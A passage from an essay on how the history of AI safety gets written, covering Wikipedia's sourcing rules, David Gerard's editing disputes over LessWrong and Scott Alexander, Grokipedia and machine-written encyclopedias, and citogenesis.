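Historians have good reasons for this emphasis. The American military establishment paid for much early AI research, and the field's first historians were often its own practitioners, who cared most about ideas. The approach can also bring to light work that the participant histories of AI safety leave out. Time reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and abuse, which helped OpenAI make ChatGPT less toxic. Under a broad definition, this labelling was part of safety research.

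One article in the issue describes how Soviet researchers came to see computers as "tools to think with". Official philosophy ruled out strong claims that machines might match human intelligence, so the researchers concentrated on how people and machines could work together. The issue's introduction doesn't apply this comparison to safety, but a historian could study whether fear of losing control was rarer in the Soviet Union. That would show how far the fear depends on first believing that a machine can think.

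This approach mostly leaves out whether the warnings are true. A historian who classes predictions as rhetoric can explain who gains from them, but can't easily tell a sincere warning from a sales pitch. The introduction also calls the output of ChatGPT and similar tools "forms of pastiche". A machine that could only imitate would be unlikely to escape anyone's control, so the description assumes an answer to safety researchers' question of whether AI could do so. It also fits the models of 2026 much less well than those of 2023.

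### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia's sourcing rules were not designed for a field that began on email lists and blogs. Editors must cite reliable sources, meaning publications with a reputation for checking facts. They grade frequently used outlets by colour, from green for reliable to dark red for those they should almost never use. They normally treat blog and forum posts as self-published and accept them only in limited cases, such as when the writer is an established expert.

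A subject is notable enough for its own Wikipedia article if independent, reliable sources have covered it in some depth. Neutrality means giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in those sources, so a view that journalists and academics ignore gets little or none. Editors may not add original research. People with a conflict of interest should disclose it and suggest changes on the article's talk page instead of making them.

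A Wikipedia editor writing about the paperclip maximizer could cite Yudkowsky's message of March 2003 to show what he wrote. The editor could not compare it with archived copies of Bostrom's homepage to establish who used the example first, because that would be original research. Someone would have to publish the comparison elsewhere before the editor could cite it.

These rules probably explain why the history section of Wikipedia's article on AI safety, as it stood in the autumn of 2026, left out Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute and LessWrong. The section went from Wiener in 1949 to a 1988 book on socially responsible AI, and then to the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009. It also mentioned Yampolskiy and Bostrom. Such a history supports the claim that AI safety came from established science, but mainly because established scientists publish in the places that Wikipedia accepts.

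The Wikipedia article is sometimes wrong despite its references. It said that Russell's centre at Berkeley opened in the same year as the open letter of 2015, but the university announced the centre in August 2016. The article described the AAAI panel as sceptical of "radical views expressed by science-fiction authors", which makes it sound as if the scientists had dismissed only fiction. But the panellists had also doubted Good's intelligence explosion, and Horvitz and Selman mentioned futurists as well as novelists.

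### LessWrong and David Gerard

Every Wikipedia article has a public history that records each change, who made it and when. In July 2024 a blogger used these histories to accuse David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator since 2004, of pursuing a grudge against the rationalist community. The blogger admitted he had strong opinions and many rationalist friends. Gerard had written more than 3,000 comments on LessWrong, most of them civil, before he turned against it. He was a leading contributor to RationalWiki, a separate website that mocks pseudoscience and is hostile to LessWrong.

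Readers of LessWrong began a short Wikipedia article about the site in March 2014, although Gerard had warned them that "Having a Wikipedia article is a curse." In July, Slate published an article on Roko's basilisk, the post Yudkowsky had deleted about a vengeful future AI. Gerard started editing the Wikipedia article two days later. According to the blogger, Gerard spent years making the basilisk more prominent, removing favourable material and linking LessWrong to neoreaction, a movement that rejects democracy.

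The link between LessWrong and neoreaction had some basis, since TechCrunch had reported in passing that neoreactionaries sometimes turned up on the site. Gerard added a survey in which fewer than 2 per cent of LessWrong's members identified with the movement, but later removed it. He helped a friend research and edit a book that discussed both groups, then cited a published essay about the book. In 2019 another editor deleted the section on neoreaction, arguing that its sources had taken the claim from earlier versions of the Wikipedia article or from RationalWiki. Gerard appealed to a noticeboard for fringe theories, and the section stayed.

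A dispute over the blogger Scott Alexander ended differently, with Wikipedia editors voting to ban Gerard from the subject. Gerard said he had sent the New York Times a great deal of material for its critical February 2021 article on Alexander's blog. He then defended the use of that article on Wikipedia and dismissed responses to it as unreliable sources. Under Wikipedia's policy, someone who is in a significant dispute with a person, or is an "avowed rival", should not edit that person's biography.

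Gerard denied that he had a conflict of interest and asked his accusers to identify specific edits that proved one. In an earlier dispute about effective altruism, he had argued that someone who criticises a fringe movement is not in the same position as someone who promotes it. He also said that every phrase in the Times article had several sources. When the blogger asked for comment in 2024, he replied that he couldn't see this as "any sort of productive use of my time", and suggested relying on the public record.

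That record supports the ban, because Gerard had supplied a newspaper with material about a man he openly disliked and then edited that man's article. It is weaker evidence for the larger story about a grudge, because the blogger chose a few episodes from more than 200,000 edits and had to infer Gerard's motives. One reader thought the blogger had also understated the connection between rationalists and neoreactionaries.

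Wikipedia's rules would have produced some of the same imbalance without Gerard. According to LessWrong's own account, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, almost anyone could post on the site, and other users promptly rejected Roko's arguments. Journalists wrote about the basilisk because it was strange, and they seldom covered the site's ordinary discussions. An editor who followed published coverage in good faith would still have given the basilisk more space than LessWrong's readers did. One LessWrong reader later judged that the article had become fairly reasonable.

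### Effective altruists and their critics

Wikipedia allows paid contributors to request changes if they disclose who is paying. In *Portland pol profile paid for from public purse* (2024), an article in Wikipedia's newsletter, Bri, Smallbones and colleagues describe a typical case. A city commissioner in Portland, Oregon, spent $6,400 of public money on a contractor who helped draft eight changes to his article. His staff posted them on the talk page, and a volunteer accepted half. One rejected change would have removed a mention that the commissioner had thanked a member of a right-wing group.

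Conflicts of interest over effective altruism are usually harder to see, because many editors on the subject are unpaid and either belong to the movement or dislike it, and many use pseudonyms. An editor who suspects that another works for an effective altruist charity cannot publish that person's name, since Wikipedia forbids editors to expose one another's identities. In March 2024, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which settles the site's most serious disputes, opened a case on the conflict between this rule and the one on conflicts of interest. The case, which closed in April, did not concern AI.

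Some decisions went against effective altruism's critics. Editors deleted an article about Torres, who later helped coin "TESCREAL", four times. Gerard made one of the deletions and then locked the page so that only administrators could recreate it. This counts in Gerard's favour, because he applied the rules against a critic of a movement he himself disliked. Torres has since received more coverage and has an article again.

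Wikipedia's article on TESCREAL is fairly conventional. It credits the term to Gebru and Torres, attributes their claims to them and reports some of the replies. Attribution matters because the argument concerns living people, many of whom reject the label, and because an encyclopedia that stated the genealogy as fact would be taking a side in the dispute over AI safety's origins.

### Encyclopedias written by machines

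In October 2025 Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its AI model, Grok. Each article carried a notice that Grok had checked its facts. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech collected nearly all the articles and compared them with Wikipedia's. Much of the text closely followed Wikipedia, but the references were often worse, and included dozens of links to Infowars, a conspiracy website, and Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum. This suggests that Grok either did not check the quality of sources or applied very low standards.

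Grokipedia also has a conflict of interest as a source on AI safety. Under Wikipedia's rules, Musk should disclose his history with OpenAI and let others edit its article, but his company's model writes Grokipedia's article on OpenAI.

An AI-written article can also seem to confirm Wikipedia when it is only repeating it. R&D World, a trade publication, used STORM, a Stanford program that searches the web and drafts encyclopedia articles, to write about "double descent", a pattern in which a model's errors fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows. The draft cost about half a cent and looked acceptable to a non-expert, but Bri and colleagues point out that STORM had used Wikipedia's existing article on the subject. Agreement between the two articles would therefore be almost no evidence that either was accurate.

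Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site about AI risk, covers a subject on which sources have often copied one another. One way to check it, or any similar site, for copying is to look for known mistakes, such as LessWrong's wrong date for the Singularity Institute's founding or CSER's claim that Good wrote his 1965 paper for *New Scientist*. A page that repeats one of these mistakes probably took it, directly or indirectly, from that source, but the method can't detect copying that reproduces only true statements. Scholars use shared errors in the same way to work out which medieval manuscripts were copied from which.

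### How a sentence becomes its own source

A false or unsupported sentence on Wikipedia can acquire a respectable reference. An editor adds the sentence, a journalist in a hurry repeats it without saying where it came from, and another editor cites the journalist's article to support it. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis" in 2011.

A claim about Roko's basilisk also grew as people repeated it. Wikipedia once said that Yudkowsky "had stated that it caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns". A former Wikipedia administrator checked the three references and found that none supported this. The claim seems to have come from an Observer article, which reported a rumour that one reader had had a breakdown. The rumour probably came from Roko, who had written that the idea severely worried one person at the Singularity Institute. Wikipedia's claim might still contain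 some truth, since one LessWrong reader thought that somebody probably had said something similar at the time, and Yudkowsky's comment on the post is no longer public.

The claim that neoreaction grew out of LessWrong may involve circular sourcing. Gerard cited an article in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a leading German newspaper, to support a link between the two. The blogger who criticised him suspected that the article's writer had relied on Wikipedia or RationalWiki. When asked, the newspaper said that two editors and a proofreader had read the article before publication, but that the notes for it no longer existed. The suspicion is plausible, but nobody can now confirm it.

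Wikipedia's page histories can settle many such cases. If a claim was in Wikipedia before the newspaper printed it, the newspaper is good evidence for it only if the reporter had another source. If the newspaper printed it first, the reporter didn't copy it from Wikipedia, but both could have taken it from a blog.

Wikipedia also influences the wording of academic papers. The economists Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley commissioned new encyclopedia articles on chemistry, put a randomly chosen half on Wikipedia and kept back the rest. Later scientific papers resembled the published articles more than the unpublished ones. The scientists presumably checked what they used, but they seldom cited Wikipedia, so a historian reading their papers could not tell where the wording came from.
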